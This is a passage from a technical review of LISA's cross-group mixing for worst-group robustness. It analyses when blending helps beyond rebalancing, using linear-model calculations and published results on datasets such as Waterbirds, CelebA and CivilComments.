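Real features need not be orthogonal. Suppose brighter pictures raise both x₁ and x₂, so the two are positively correlated within each group. When x₂ is unusually high, part of x₁ is probably due to brightness, and a classifier can correct for this by subtracting some of x₂. The correction helps when all the pictures have the same background. But x₂ also depends on the background, so the correction lowers the score of every bird on land.

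How far a classifier goes in this direction depends on k. For λ from Beta(α, α), the variance of λ is 1/(4(2α + 1)) and 2E[λ²] is (α + 1)/(2α + 1), so

k = Var(λ) / 2E[λ²] = 1 / (4(α + 1))

For rebalancing, k is ¼. Cross-group mixing has a smaller penalty for every positive α, because blending reduces background variation more than noise. With Beta(2, 2), the background variance falls to a fifth of its value in rebalanced data, while the noise variance falls only to three fifths. In the extreme case where every blend is half and half, all blends have the same mixture of land and water. The training data then contain no evidence that the background can vary within a class, and k is zero.

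The next table repeats the worked example with a covariance of 0.5 between the two features. These figures are again original calculations. The background weight column shows the size of the weight on x₂ relative to the weight on x₁.

| Training | k | Background weight | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0475 | 0.85 | 56.2% | 97.6% |
| Cross-group, always half and half | 0 | 0.50 | 71.8% | 95.8% |
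| Cross-group, Beta(2, 2) | 1/12 | 0.38 | 76.2% | 94.2% |
| Cross-group, uniform λ | 1/8 | 0.33 | 77.5% | 93.5% |
| Rebalancing | 1/4 | 0.25 | 79.7% | 91.7% |

Mixing still does much better than ordinary training, but it no longer matches rebalancing, and the gap grows as the blends become more even. As α approaches 0, the blends become almost identical to unmixed pictures, and the result approaches that of rebalancing. In this example, the benefit comes from balancing the groups, and blending reduces it.

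If the covariance were −0.5 instead, the worst-group accuracies of mixing and rebalancing would be the same, but the worst groups would be the majority groups from training.

A classifier that ignored x₂ would have an accuracy of 84.1% in every group, which is higher than the worst-group accuracy of any method in the table. Mixing and rebalancing don't produce this classifier because they minimise an average error, and giving x₂ some weight lowers that average. The half-and-half classifier has the weights Σ⁻¹Δ_D, which Yao and colleagues describe as the invariant prediction rule. These weights would give 87.6% in every group with a separate threshold for each background, but with a single threshold they give the lowest worst-group accuracy of the mixing and rebalancing methods in the table.

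Same-attribute mixing changes k in the opposite direction. Both pictures in a pair have the same background, so blending averages out some of the noise but leaves the background at full strength. The variances that Yao and colleagues derive give k = (2α + 1)/(4(α + 1)), or 5/12 for Beta(2, 2). In the example with correlated noise, this gives a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, slightly above rebalancing. This might partly explain why same-attribute mixing did a little better than cross-group mixing in the LISA experiments, though the experiments did not test that explanation.

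### Why a small minority group limits the method

With limited data, the fitted weights differ from the ideal ones. Welfert and colleagues give upper bounds on how fast the squared difference shrinks, where n_min is the number of samples in the smallest group:

| Training | Order of the squared error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | p/n |
| Rebalancing by weighting the loss | p/n |
| Rebalancing by dropping samples | p/n_min |
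| Cross-group mixing | p log(n)/n + p/n_min |

Yao and colleagues proved the bound for mixing, and their proof shows where the term p/n_min comes from. The mean of the blended waterbirds is halfway between the mean of the waterbirds on water and the mean of those on land. The Waterbirds dataset has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. If those 56 birds happen to be unusually dark, the half of each blend that comes from them will on average be too dark as well, no matter how many blends are made by pairing them with the 1,057 waterbirds on water in different ratios.

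More features make this worse, and a ResNet-50 passes 2,048 of them to its last layer. If each had independent noise of variance 1, the expected squared error in the mean of the blended waterbirds would be more than 9, while the squared distance between the classes in the worked example is 4. This estimate overstates the problem because features in a trained network are far from independent. Still, LISA's guarantee is informative only when the number of features, p, is small compared with the number of minority samples, and here there are 2,048 features and 56 minority samples.

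Weighting's apparent advantage over mixing in the table is doubtful, because a weighted average that gives both backgrounds equal influence also depends on the same 56 pictures for half its value. If the minority share n_min/n stays fixed as the dataset grows, the bounds p/n and p/n_min differ only by a constant factor, which is about 86 for Waterbirds.

In simulations by Welfert and colleagues, where the minority group made up about 3% of each class, the weights converged at similar rates under all the methods. Dropping samples gave a higher worst-group error than weighting or mixing when the dataset was very small, but this difference disappeared as the dataset grew. They also found that the methods performed similarly on three real datasets.

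*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) gives a more exact analysis of limited data for imbalance between classes. It lets the number of features grow in proportion to the number of samples. In one setting, the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five samples. The usual weight for the rarer class would be 4, but the paper's formula gives an optimal weight of 7. With that weight, the worst-class error is 5.5%, compared with 9.1% for dropping samples. With unlimited data, the error is 2.3% for either method. So weighting and dropping can stop being equivalent at realistic sample sizes. The analysis does not include mixing, and whether mixing would perform more like weighting or dropping is an open question.

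### What the linear model leaves out

The theory takes the features as given, so it describes refitting only the last layer. LISA trains the whole network and, according to the measurements on Waterbirds, also changes the features. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) notes that refitting the last layer works only if the network has already learned both the real features and the shortcut. The worked example assumes this by including a feature for the bird. Neither the example nor any other formula for w can show whether cross-group mixing helps a network learn such a feature in the first place, which would be an advantage over rebalancing.

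The theory also assumes blended features, while LISA usually blends pixels. The features of a picture that is half lake and half forest may not be halfway between those of the two originals. The experiment on CivilComments matches the theory most closely because LISA blended feature vectors there.

Large networks also differ from this linear classifier in that they routinely memorise their training set, which a linear classifier with two features and unlimited data cannot do. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar review earlier research showing that once a model fits every training sample, weighting the loss can lose its effect entirely, while dropping samples still helps. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports a "catastrophic collapse" when fine-tuned networks train with weighted or repeated samples to balance the classes. It proposes dropping some majority samples and repeating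 minority samples to make up the remaining difference. Blending might help a network by making the few minority pictures harder to memorise, but a model that cannot memorise can't show whether it does.

The loss function can also change the conclusions. With squared error, random mixup is no worse than ordinary training. With cross-entropy, it can be worse, as Chidambaram and Ge (2024) found for linear classifiers in *For Better or For Worse?*. When one feature is nearly constant within each class, as a fixed background might be, random mixup puts almost all the weight on that feature, even if another separates the classes better. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights puts substantial weight on the better feature. Their experiments on images with artificial shortcuts showed the same pattern. They trace the effect to blended labels. Cross-group mixing does not blend labels, so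 this result is no reason to expect it to fail in the same way.

The shape of each group's distribution is probably a smaller concern. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) proves that rebalancing improves on ordinary training in the same parallelogram model for symmetric distributions in general, not only Gaussian ones. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also uses the Gaussian model, and supports its assumption of a shared covariance by citing evidence that deep networks' features have largely the same covariance in every group.

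It is harder to defend the assumption that a group's training and test samples come from the same distribution. LISA did poorly on the altered Waterbirds, where seabirds replaced waterfowl in the test set. In the linear model, such a change moves the minority group's mean, so the four test means may no longer form the parallelogram that the formulas depend on.

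## How much of the gain is rebalancing

LISA selects which images to pair and then blends them. Selection alone changes how often each group appears in training. In the linear model, this change in proportions explains the benefit, and blending can reduce that benefit. A full network might behave differently, because blending could also affect which features it learns.

### Counting the images

In a class with 950 majority images and 50 minority images, cross-group mixing gives each image a partner with the other attribute value. Each of the 1,000 pairs made in one pass through the data contains one minority image, so the 50 minority images are used 1,000 times. The mixing ratio averages ½, so minority images supply half of the blended material, although they make up only 5% of the class.

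Minority images make up half of the images being blended, whatever their share of the class. If that share is p, they make up p of the originals and 1 − p of the partners, which average to ½. Training on the same 2,000 images without blending them would rebalance the class by repeating its minority samples.

When the attribute has more than two values, mixing balances them only partially. If three values make up 90%, 5% and 5% of a class, mixing each sample with a random partner that has a different value brings the shares to about 50%, 25% and 25%.

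The next table gives the same count for Waterbirds. It shows how often several pairing rules use each group when batches come from the whole training set.

| Pairing rule | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 73.0% | 22.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Different class, any background | 47.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
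| Different background, any class | 49.2% | 42.6% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Different background, same class (cross-group) | 38.4% | 11.6% | 38.4% | 11.6% |
| Same background, different class (same-attribute) | 37.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 37.1% |

Cross-group and same-attribute mixing are the only rules here that remove the correlation between bird and background. Requiring only that the paired samples differ in class makes the classes equal in size, but 95% of each class still appears on its usual background. Same-attribute mixing also balances the classes, while cross-group mixing leaves them at the original 77% landbirds.

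### LISA against other ways of mixing

Yao and colleagues compared LISA with random mixup and with within-group mixing, which blends only samples that share both class and attribute. They ran both alternatives with and without upweighting. The table shows worst-group accuracies.

| Training | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
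| Upweighting, no mixing | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Random mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Random mixup, upweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| Within-group mixing | 24.0% | 68.0% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Within-group mixing, upweighting | 71.6% | 87.1% | 87.8% | 69.3% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

Upweighting removes most of the difference between random mixup and LISA on the three image datasets. It raises random mixup by 29.4 points on Waterbirds and 41.6 on CelebA, which leaves LISA ahead by 3.6 and 1.3 points. The choice of pairs matters little once the groups have equal weight, since random and within-group mixing finish within 1.5 points of each other on all three datasets.

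Mixing still helps on CelebA and Colored MNIST. On CelebA, upweighting alone reaches 83.3% accuracy, and adding either random or within-group mixing raises it to about 88%. On Colored MNIST, adding either kind raises accuracy from 66.0% to almost 72%. Mixing almost any pairs therefore gives most of LISA's advantage over upweighting on these two datasets. On Waterbirds, adding either kind of mixing to upweighting lowers accuracy slightly.

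On CivilComments, by contrast, upweighting does not help random mixup, and LISA scores 6.5 points more than the two combined. Random mixup, within-group mixing and upweighting each improve on ordinary training by 11 to 13 points, but combining them adds almost nothing, so they may be correcting the same problem. LISA scores 3.3 points more than the best of these alternatives, which is the table's best evidence for cross-group pairs in particular, because LISA used no same-attribute mixing on this dataset.

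Across the four datasets, upweighting alone achieves between 80% and 95% of LISA's gain over ordinary training. The remaining 5% to 20% does not isolate the effect of mixing, because the effects of the two methods overlap. On CivilComments, for example, random mixup without any weighting achieves two thirds of the gain.

Yao and colleagues concluded that LISA's gains come from cancelling the shortcut, not simply from augmenting the data. The poor results of random mixup on Waterbirds and CelebA support this. But LISA's choice of which samples to pair can cancel the shortcut without any blending, and Yao and colleagues did not train a network on the unblended pairs.

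### Keeping the pairs but not blending them

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad ran that missing test in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*. They selected pairs by the same rules but put both samples into the batch unblended, each with its own label, then randomly dropped half of the samples to keep the batch size the same. Any difference from ordinary training must come from which samples the network sees. Any further difference between this version and the blended one shows the effect of blending.

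They tried up to eight pairing rules per dataset, usually with nine runs per method. They also reran every baseline in their own code, because published results varied considerably even for supposedly identical methods. All five datasets had shown gains from selective mixup in earlier work. Besides Waterbirds and CivilComments, they used three datasets in which the attribute is a time period:

- yearbook portraits, which the model classifies as male or female
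- titles of scientific preprints, which it sorts into 172 subject categories
- hospital records, from which it predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 15 days

The paper presents the accuracies as bar charts, so the table describes the results in words.

| Dataset | Selecting pairs without blending | Effect of blending |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | The best rule does about as well as equal sampling of groups | None for the best rule |
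| CivilComments | The best rule helps, but no rule beats equal sampling of groups | Makes the best rule worse |
| Yearbook portraits | Helps only if the partners differ in class | Clear gain if the partners share a class |
| Preprint titles | Improves on ordinary training | A further gain of similar size across rules |
| Hospital records | Pairing across classes does as well as equal sampling of classes | Small gain |

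On Waterbirds, the pairing rules ranked in a similar order with and without blending, with same-attribute mixing first and cross-group mixing second. This may be because only same-attribute mixing also evens out the classes (see the counts above).

Cross-group mixing ranked last of the seven rules tested on CivilComments, although LISA had reached 72.6% worst-group accuracy there with cross-group mixing alone. Class proportions may explain this difference too. Most comments are not toxic, and cross-group pairing does not change that, whereas sampling the two classes equally greatly improved worst-group accuracy. For LISA, Yao and colleagues drew a separate batch from each group, which also balances the classes. Cross-group mixing may therefore need a separate correction for unequal classes.

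The yearbook portraits provide the best evidence that blending itself helps. Mixing portraits of the same class, without regard to period, does not change the proportion of any class or period, so its clear advantage over ordinary training must come from blending. Adding equal sampling of the classes gave the best result of any method on this dataset, so the two remedies complement each other here.

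### When the test data are less balanced

If selection works by evening out the training data, it should help when the test data are more balanced than the training data and do harm when they are less balanced. Teney and colleagues found that the classes were more balanced in the test data than in the training data in all three time-based datasets. In the hospital records, for example, the larger class makes up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data.

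They then swapped the training and test data in the yearbook dataset. The original version trains on portraits from 1930 to 1970 and tests on later ones, where the numbers of men and women are closer to equal. After the swap, the test data were less balanced than the training data, and the methods that had helped became harmful. The blending operation was the same in both directions, so this is good evidence that the change in proportions affects the results.

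Rebalancing can also go too far. On the preprint titles, sampling all 172 categories equally did very badly because the test distribution was closer to the training distribution than to an equal one. When the researchers instead sampled the categories in their test proportions, which is not possible in practice, accuracy fitted the trend they had found across the other methods.

Worst-group accuracy favours balanced groups because it counts every group equally, however rare. This makes Waterbirds and CivilComments favourable tests for any method that rebalances. Average accuracy on data with the original proportions would improve less, or fall.

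Teney and colleagues wrote in their 2023 preprint that resampling explained "much" of the improvement in earlier work, but changed this to "some" in the 2024 published version. The weaker wording fits the yearbook and preprint results, where blending clearly helps. They also list CivilComments among the datasets where blending helps, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the best pairing rule did better there without blending.

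Their experiments give limited evidence on whether cross-group mixing improves the features a network learns. The main results on Waterbirds and CivilComments come from linear classifiers trained on fixed features, which mixing could not change. When they trained the whole network on Waterbirds, the only pairing rule they tested was same-attribute mixing. They did test cross-group mixing with full training on CivilComments, but with a very small language model and one run per method.

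### Mixing and rebalancing in the last layer

Welfert and colleagues also kept the features fixed. They trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset's training images, then compared four ways of refitting its last layer on the validation images, using a strong penalty that sets many weights to zero. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the worst-group error over ten runs, and a lower error is better.

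| Refitting method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.1% ± 0.0 | 56.7% ± 0.0 | 14.5% ± 0.0 |
| Dropping majority samples | 7.0% ± 0.4 | 19.3% ± 3.1 | 9.9% ± 0.8 |
| Weighting the loss | 5.4% ± 0.0 | 21.7% ± 0.0 | 10.0% ± 0.0 |
| Cross-group mixing | 6.2% ± 0.4 | 22.9% ± 1.5 | 10.0% ± 0.7 |

The three remedies perform almost identically on Waterbirds, as the equivalence theorem predicts for the idealised data it assumes. But this dataset is an undemanding test, because bird and background are uncorrelated in the validation images. Even ordinary refitting had an error of only 14.5%.

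On CelebA, weighting, dropping samples and cross-group mixing all reduce the error by at least 33 points, and mixing reduces it least. The 3.6-point gap between mixing and dropping is only slightly larger than the standard deviation for dropping, so mixing may not be worse, but there is no sign that it is better. On Colored MNIST, weighting does slightly better than mixing, and mixing does slightly better than dropping.

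Hill and colleagues found that group balance also explains most of the success of last-layer retraining in general. They varied the ratio of minority to majority samples from 0.05 to 1, both in the original training data and in the held-out data used to refit the last layer. Refitting clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. At any given ratio, refitting gave similar results to training a whole network with that ratio.

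On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. This matters for cross-group mixing because it always gives two attribute values equal shares within a class, while weighting and sampling allow other ratios.

### What blending could add

The argument for blending is that there are few minority images. Rebalancing by repetition keeps showing the network the same 56 waterbirds on land. A large network can memorise them, and giving them extra weight may then have little effect. Cross-group mixing can combine those 56 images with 1,057 waterbirds on water in 59,192 different pairs, each at any mixing ratio. The network almost never sees the same input twice, which should make memorising harder.

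As in the linear model, those pairs contain less new information than you would expect from their number. Blending varies what appears alongside the 56 birds, but it cannot add a species or pose that none of them has.

Yao and colleagues found that within-group mixing without upweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 58.3% on CelebA and from 63.7% to 68.0% on Waterbirds. This mixing changes neither the group sizes nor the correlation between class and attribute. A plausible explanation for the gain is that blending limits memorisation, although they did not measure this. The gain is far smaller than the one from upweighting.

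Their experiments on new attribute values provide better evidence for mixing across attributes. In RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells with 1,139 classes, the attribute is the experimental batch, and the test images come from batches absent from training. LISA paired images of the same class here without regard to batch, so the pairing itself did not rebalance anything. These were the average accuracies:

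| Training on RxRx1 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.9% ± 0.4 |
| Random mixup | 26.5% ± 0.5 |
| Same class, same batch | 24.4% ± 0.2 |
| Same class, any batch (LISA) | 31.9% ± 0.8 |

Blending within a batch lowered accuracy by more than five points, while allowing partners from other batches raised it by two. This pattern is hard to explain by rebalancing or by a general benefit of blending. The gain is modest, though, and it concerns new attribute values rather than rare combinations of familiar ones. LISA used the same pairing rule on FMoW, a satellite-image dataset, and worst-group accuracy there was about three points higher than with ordinary training.

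The same researchers also tested datasets without a shortcut. Random mixup did better than LISA on these, which suggests that restricting which samples can be mixed lowers performance when there is no spurious correlation to remove.

### Where cross-group mixing stands now

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use LISA as a baseline, but many copy its scores from earlier work. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lists the 2022 figures for the standard datasets and adds new runs on its own altered versions of them, in which the minority group changes between training and testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the standard version, then on the altered one.

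| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 73.3% / 42.9% | 89.2% / 79.1% | 89.3% / 60.6% |
| Balanced last-layer retraining | 59.8% / 28.0% | 90.2% / 89.2% | 80.7% / 50.3% |
| GroupDRO | 73.1% / 65.9% | 90.6% / 91.7% | 89.3% / 59.8% |
| PDE | 72.6% / 65.3% | 90.3% / 84.4% | 91.0% / 56.3% |
| Hierarchical method | 73.6% / 71.8% | 90.8% / 93.7% | 90.4% / 72.1% |

Progressive data expansion (PDE) starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the remaining data. The hierarchical method extends GroupDRO by training on the most harmful small changes to each sample's features, and allows larger changes in smaller groups.

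LISA is well ahead of balanced last-layer retraining on both versions of Colored MNIST and CelebA, but on Waterbirds last-layer retraining leads by one point on the standard version and by ten on the altered one. The retraining in this comparison uses a balanced subset of the training data, which the network has already seen. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained on validation data instead and reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, so the choice of retraining data may matter as much as the choice between the two methods.

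The hierarchical method beats LISA by less than two points on each standard dataset, but by 11 to 29 points on the altered ones. It prepares the network for minority samples unlike those in the training data, while cross-group mixing only recombines existing training samples.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* compares LISA with resampling and its own method, SCER. SCER adds a loss term that discourages the final layer from relying on feature differences between attribute values. The LISA and resampling scores below come from the earlier benchmark by Yang and colleagues. MetaShift is a dataset of photographs in which the background is the shortcut.

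| Dataset | Resampling | LISA | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.7% ± 1.2 | 88.7% ± 0.6 | 91.2% ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 87.4% ± 0.8 | 86.3% ± 1.2 | 91.4% ± 0.1 |
| MetaShift | 85.6% ± 0.4 | 84.1% ± 0.4 | 86.7% ± 0.8 |
| CivilComments | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 73.7% ± 0.3 | 74.0% ± 1.0 |
| MultiNLI | 72.3% ± 0.8 | 73.3% ± 1.0 | 76.8% ± 0.5 |

LISA and resampling are within 1.5 points of each other on every dataset except Waterbirds, where LISA leads by 11 points. The resampled network may well do worse there because it memorises the few minority images it sees repeatedly. But upweighting came within 1.2 points of LISA on Waterbirds in 2022, so the size of any advantage from mixing appears to depend on how carefully one trains the rebalanced network.

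New runs on Colored MNIST show the opposite problem. Here the researchers increased the share of training images in which colour matches the class:

| Colour matches class | Ordinary training | Resampling | LISA | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 73.6% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 70.8% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| 95% | 10.1% | 70.7% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| 99% | 8.5% | 45.4% | 10.2% | 56.0% |

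Up to 95%, LISA is slightly ahead of resampling. At 99%, LISA does hardly better than ordinary training, while resampling still reaches 45.4%. The standard deviations across runs at 99% are large, at 8 points for LISA and 10 for resampling, but the gap between the two methods is 35 points.

Rebalancing cannot explain this failure, because LISA rebalances too. A possible cause is that LISA overlaps the minority digit with another digit in nearly every blend, whereas resampling repeats the few minority images intact. LISA normally includes same-attribute mixing as well, so a run with cross-group mixing alone would be needed to tell which mixing rule causes the failure.

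## What the method needs from the groups and the data

LISA stopped working on Colored MNIST when 99% of the training images had the colour typical of their class. At 100%, mixing across groups is impossible because each class appears in only one colour. The method can also fail when the correlation is weaker, for instance if the recorded attribute is not the one the network relies on, or if blending damages the features that identify the class as well as the shortcut.

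### Each class needs both attribute values

Giannone and colleagues, whose method Just Mix Once also blends samples of one class across groups, state that it does not work when shortcut and label coincide perfectly. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, the labels fit "waterbird" and "water" equally well, so the training data don't show which one the classifier should learn. Rebalancing has the same problem, because the minority groups contain no samples to upweight. The network may still learn to recognise the birds, as Kirichenko and colleagues found when they trained one without minority images, but the data contain no evidence that the background should count for less.

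A class can also have several attribute values that are all typical of it. In the version of MetaShift that Yao and colleagues used, the training cats are on sofas or beds, and the test images show cats and dogs on shelves. Cross-group mixing can blend a cat on a sofa with a cat on a bed, but both backgrounds are bedroom or living-room furniture. The researchers tried four sets of training backgrounds for the dogs, increasingly different from the shelves. Between the most and least similar sets, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.1% to 33.2% with ordinary training and from 81.3% to 37.5% with LISA. LISA's lead was larger with the least similar set, but LISA prevented only a small part of the drop.

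The benchmark of Yang and colleagues includes NICO++, a dataset with many missing combinations of class and context. It has 60 classes of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. The researchers removed every combination with fewer than 75 images from the training data but kept it in the test data. Worst-group accuracy was 42.7% for both LISA and random mixup, against 37.6% for ordinary training. Blending therefore helped on this dataset, but choosing the pairs by context was no better than choosing them at random.

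### Creating the missing combinations

One way to fill an empty group is to build its images from parts of other images. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) splits images into parts and combines parts of different images, so that a bird from one photograph can appear on the background of another. This suits Waterbirds, whose images were originally made by cutting and pasting. It suits CelebA less well, because a person's gender can't be cut out of a portrait separately from the hair.

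Another way is to generate new images. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, do this without any attribute labels:

1. CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, converts the training images into features. A clustering algorithm then groups similar images within each class.
2. The researchers fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion and teach it a new "word" for each cluster.
3. The generator produces as many new images as the training set contains, with small clusters getting the most weight.
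4. A classifier trains on the real and generated images together. The researchers then refit its last layer on a second generated set, which represents the clusters equally.

The clusters matched the shortcut well on Waterbirds (93.7% purity) and CelebA (98.2%), but less well on MetaShift (72.5%). Luo and colleagues estimate that generation raised the share of landbirds on water in Waterbirds from 3.8% to 21.6%, and the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5%. The table shows worst-group accuracies from their paper. Decompose-and-Compose used group labels on the validation set, but SAGE does not need them.

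| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Generated training images only | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Generated images for the last layer only | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| SAGE (both) | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |

Most of SAGE's gain on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from refitting the last layer on balanced images. Adding generated images to the training set helps less, and only if they target the rare clusters. When the researchers added the same number of images from an unmodified generator, accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 70.5%.

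SAGE mostly generates more images of rare class-background combinations, and it does not create combinations missing from the data. Two of its clusters on Waterbirds, one of landbirds on water and one of waterbirds on land, had only 25 images each. Each cluster contains only one class, so if the data had no waterbirds on land, the generator would have no cluster from which to learn that combination. The learned words reproduced their backgrounds even without a class name in the prompt, so a word for "land" learned from landbirds might also work for waterbirds, though SAGE does not combine words and classes in this way.

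The MetaShift result is more encouraging. In this version of the dataset, the training images show cats only with sofas and beds and dogs only with benches and bikes, so the background fully predicts the class. SAGE still raised worst-group accuracy by about 15 points. But the test images show both animals on shelves, which is easier than testing on dogs on sofas, because a shelf is less strongly associated with the wrong class.

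### The recorded attribute must be the shortcut

Cross-group mixing breaks the correlation between the class and the recorded attribute. It also weakens other shortcuts that are correlated with that attribute. For example, if lake pictures are brighter than forest pictures, blending them also varies the brightness. Mixing does not affect a shortcut that is unrelated to the recorded attribute within each class.

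Suppose each bird photograph in the worked example also carries one of two agency watermarks, which nobody recorded. The watermark matches the class in 95% of each class's images, as the background does, and the two are independent within a class. The next table adds a watermark feature to the linear model, with the same strength and noise as the background feature. The mixing pairs images by background. The table's figures are original calculations.

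| Background | Watermark | Share of each class | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, cross-group mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 90.25% | 95.7% | 91.9% |
| Rare | Usual | 4.75% | 75.3% | 91.9% |
| Usual | Rare | 4.75% | 75.3% | 57.7% |
| Rare | Rare | 0.25% | 36.3% | 57.7% |

Mixing removes the weight on the background but does not change the weight on the watermark relative to the bird. The model does much worse than before on images with the usual background and a misleading watermark, because the background no longer outweighs the watermark. Someone who measured worst-group accuracy by background alone would miss this drop and see a clear success. If watermarks are distributed the same way in the test data as in training, accuracy after mixing is 90.2% on both backgrounds, compared with 73.3% on the rare background after ordinary training.

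Yang and colleagues mention this danger among the limitations of their benchmark, which considers one attribute at a time. They cite Li and colleagues (2022), who found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

If both attributes are known, pairing images that differ in both is a possible remedy, but it needs far more data. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, about nine landbirds and three waterbirds would have both a rare background and a rare watermark. Nearly every waterbird with the usual background and watermark would have to be paired with one of those three. Pairing by background in half of the batches and by watermark in the other half avoids this shortage, but it removes only half of each difference between the class averages.

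The opposite mistake is to treat a genuine feature as a shortcut. If someone grouped the images by beak shape instead of background, the groups would be unbalanced in much the same way, because waterbirds and landbirds often have different beaks. Cross-group mixing would blend waterbirds with different beaks and teach the classifier to ignore a feature that helps identify them.

Many real attributes fall between these two cases. Yao and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts health risks and learns to associate them with age or gender. If the association does not hold among the patients a hospital uses the model on, it is a shortcut. If the disease is more common in older patients everywhere, age is evidence, and a classifier that ignores it will make more mistakes. Yang and colleagues warn that methods of this kind usually lower overall accuracy on data like the training data,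 which could do more harm than good where overall accuracy matters most. The training data cannot show whether a correlation will persist, so someone who knows the subject has to decide.

An attribute can also change which features distinguish the class. For example, whether a phrase is toxic may depend on which group it refers to. Blending the vectors of two toxic comments about different identities assumes that what makes them toxic is similar enough to be preserved in the average.

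### What happens without attribute labels

Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods with attribute labels on both training and validation data, on validation data only, and on neither. When the training data have no attribute labels, methods that use groups use classes instead. GroupDRO and resampling can still balance the classes, but LISA has no attribute by which to choose partners, so it becomes plain mixup and its scores are identical to mixup's.

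The next table compares these scores with those obtained when the attributes were known. The last column gives the scores for random mixup, also with known attributes, on three of the datasets. Mixup does not use attributes in training, but the researchers could still use them to tune it.

| Dataset | LISA or random mixup, attributes unknown | LISA, attributes known | Random mixup, attributes known |
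|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.5% | 88.7% | – |
| CelebA | 57.8% | 86.3% | – |
| CivilComments | 65.8% | 73.7% | – |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 73.3% | – |
| MetaShift | 79.0% | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| NICO++ | 30.0% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.1% |

With the labels, LISA scores 28.5 points higher on CelebA and 11.2 points higher on Waterbirds. Better pairs don't account for all of the improvement, because random mixup also improved when the researchers could choose its settings by worst-group accuracy. This explains the whole difference on NICO++ and about two fifths of it on MetaShift and MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays in which the attribute combines race and gender.

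Without attribute labels, LISA is a poor choice on CelebA. It scored 57.8%, barely above ordinary training at 57.6%, while sampling the classes equally reached 74.1%. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining without attribute labels scored 89.0%, slightly more than LISA with them. Retraining works there without the labels because bird and background are uncorrelated in the validation images.

Group labels are easier to do without on the validation data than on the training data. Yang and colleagues compared several criteria for when to stop training against stopping at the point that is best on the test data. Choosing the point with the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.2 points on average across the 12 datasets. Choosing the point with the highest accuracy on the worst class lowered it by only 2.4 points, and that requires only class labels. LISA therefore depends most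 on the group labels in the training data, which are also the most numerous.

### How strong the correlation must be

Restricting the choice of partners makes sense only if there is a correlation to break. Yao and colleagues measured its strength with Cramér's V, a statistic that is 0 when class and attribute are unrelated and 1 when they are as closely related as possible. For each combination of class y and attribute value d, it compares the actual number of samples k with the number k̃ that one would expect if the two were independent:

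V = √( Σ (k − k̃)² / k̃ ÷ (N · min(|Y| − 1, |D| − 1)) )

N is the number of samples, and |Y| and |D| are the numbers of classes and attribute values. In Waterbirds, 23.2% of the images show waterbirds and 74.1% have land backgrounds, so if class and background were independent, about 825 images would show waterbirds on land instead of 56. Each of the four groups differs from its expected count by the same 769 images, and V is 0.87. With two classes and two attribute values, V equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation.

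The table lists V for the nine datasets on which the researchers tested LISA, along with the partners LISA used and its gain over ordinary training. The Amazon task is to predict star ratings from product reviews, and the Camelyon17 task is to detect tumours in images of lymph nodes. Camelyon17 and RxRx1 use average accuracy, Amazon uses accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, and the rest use accuracy for the worst group.

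| Dataset | Attribute | Cramér's V | Partners in LISA | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Identity mentioned | 0.87 | Same class, different attribute | 16.6 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.87 | Both rules | 25.5 |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | 0.60 | Both rules | 73.3 |
| MetaShift | Background | 0.49 | Same class, different attribute | 2.1 |
| Amazon | Reviewer | 0.34 | Same class, different attribute | 0.9 |
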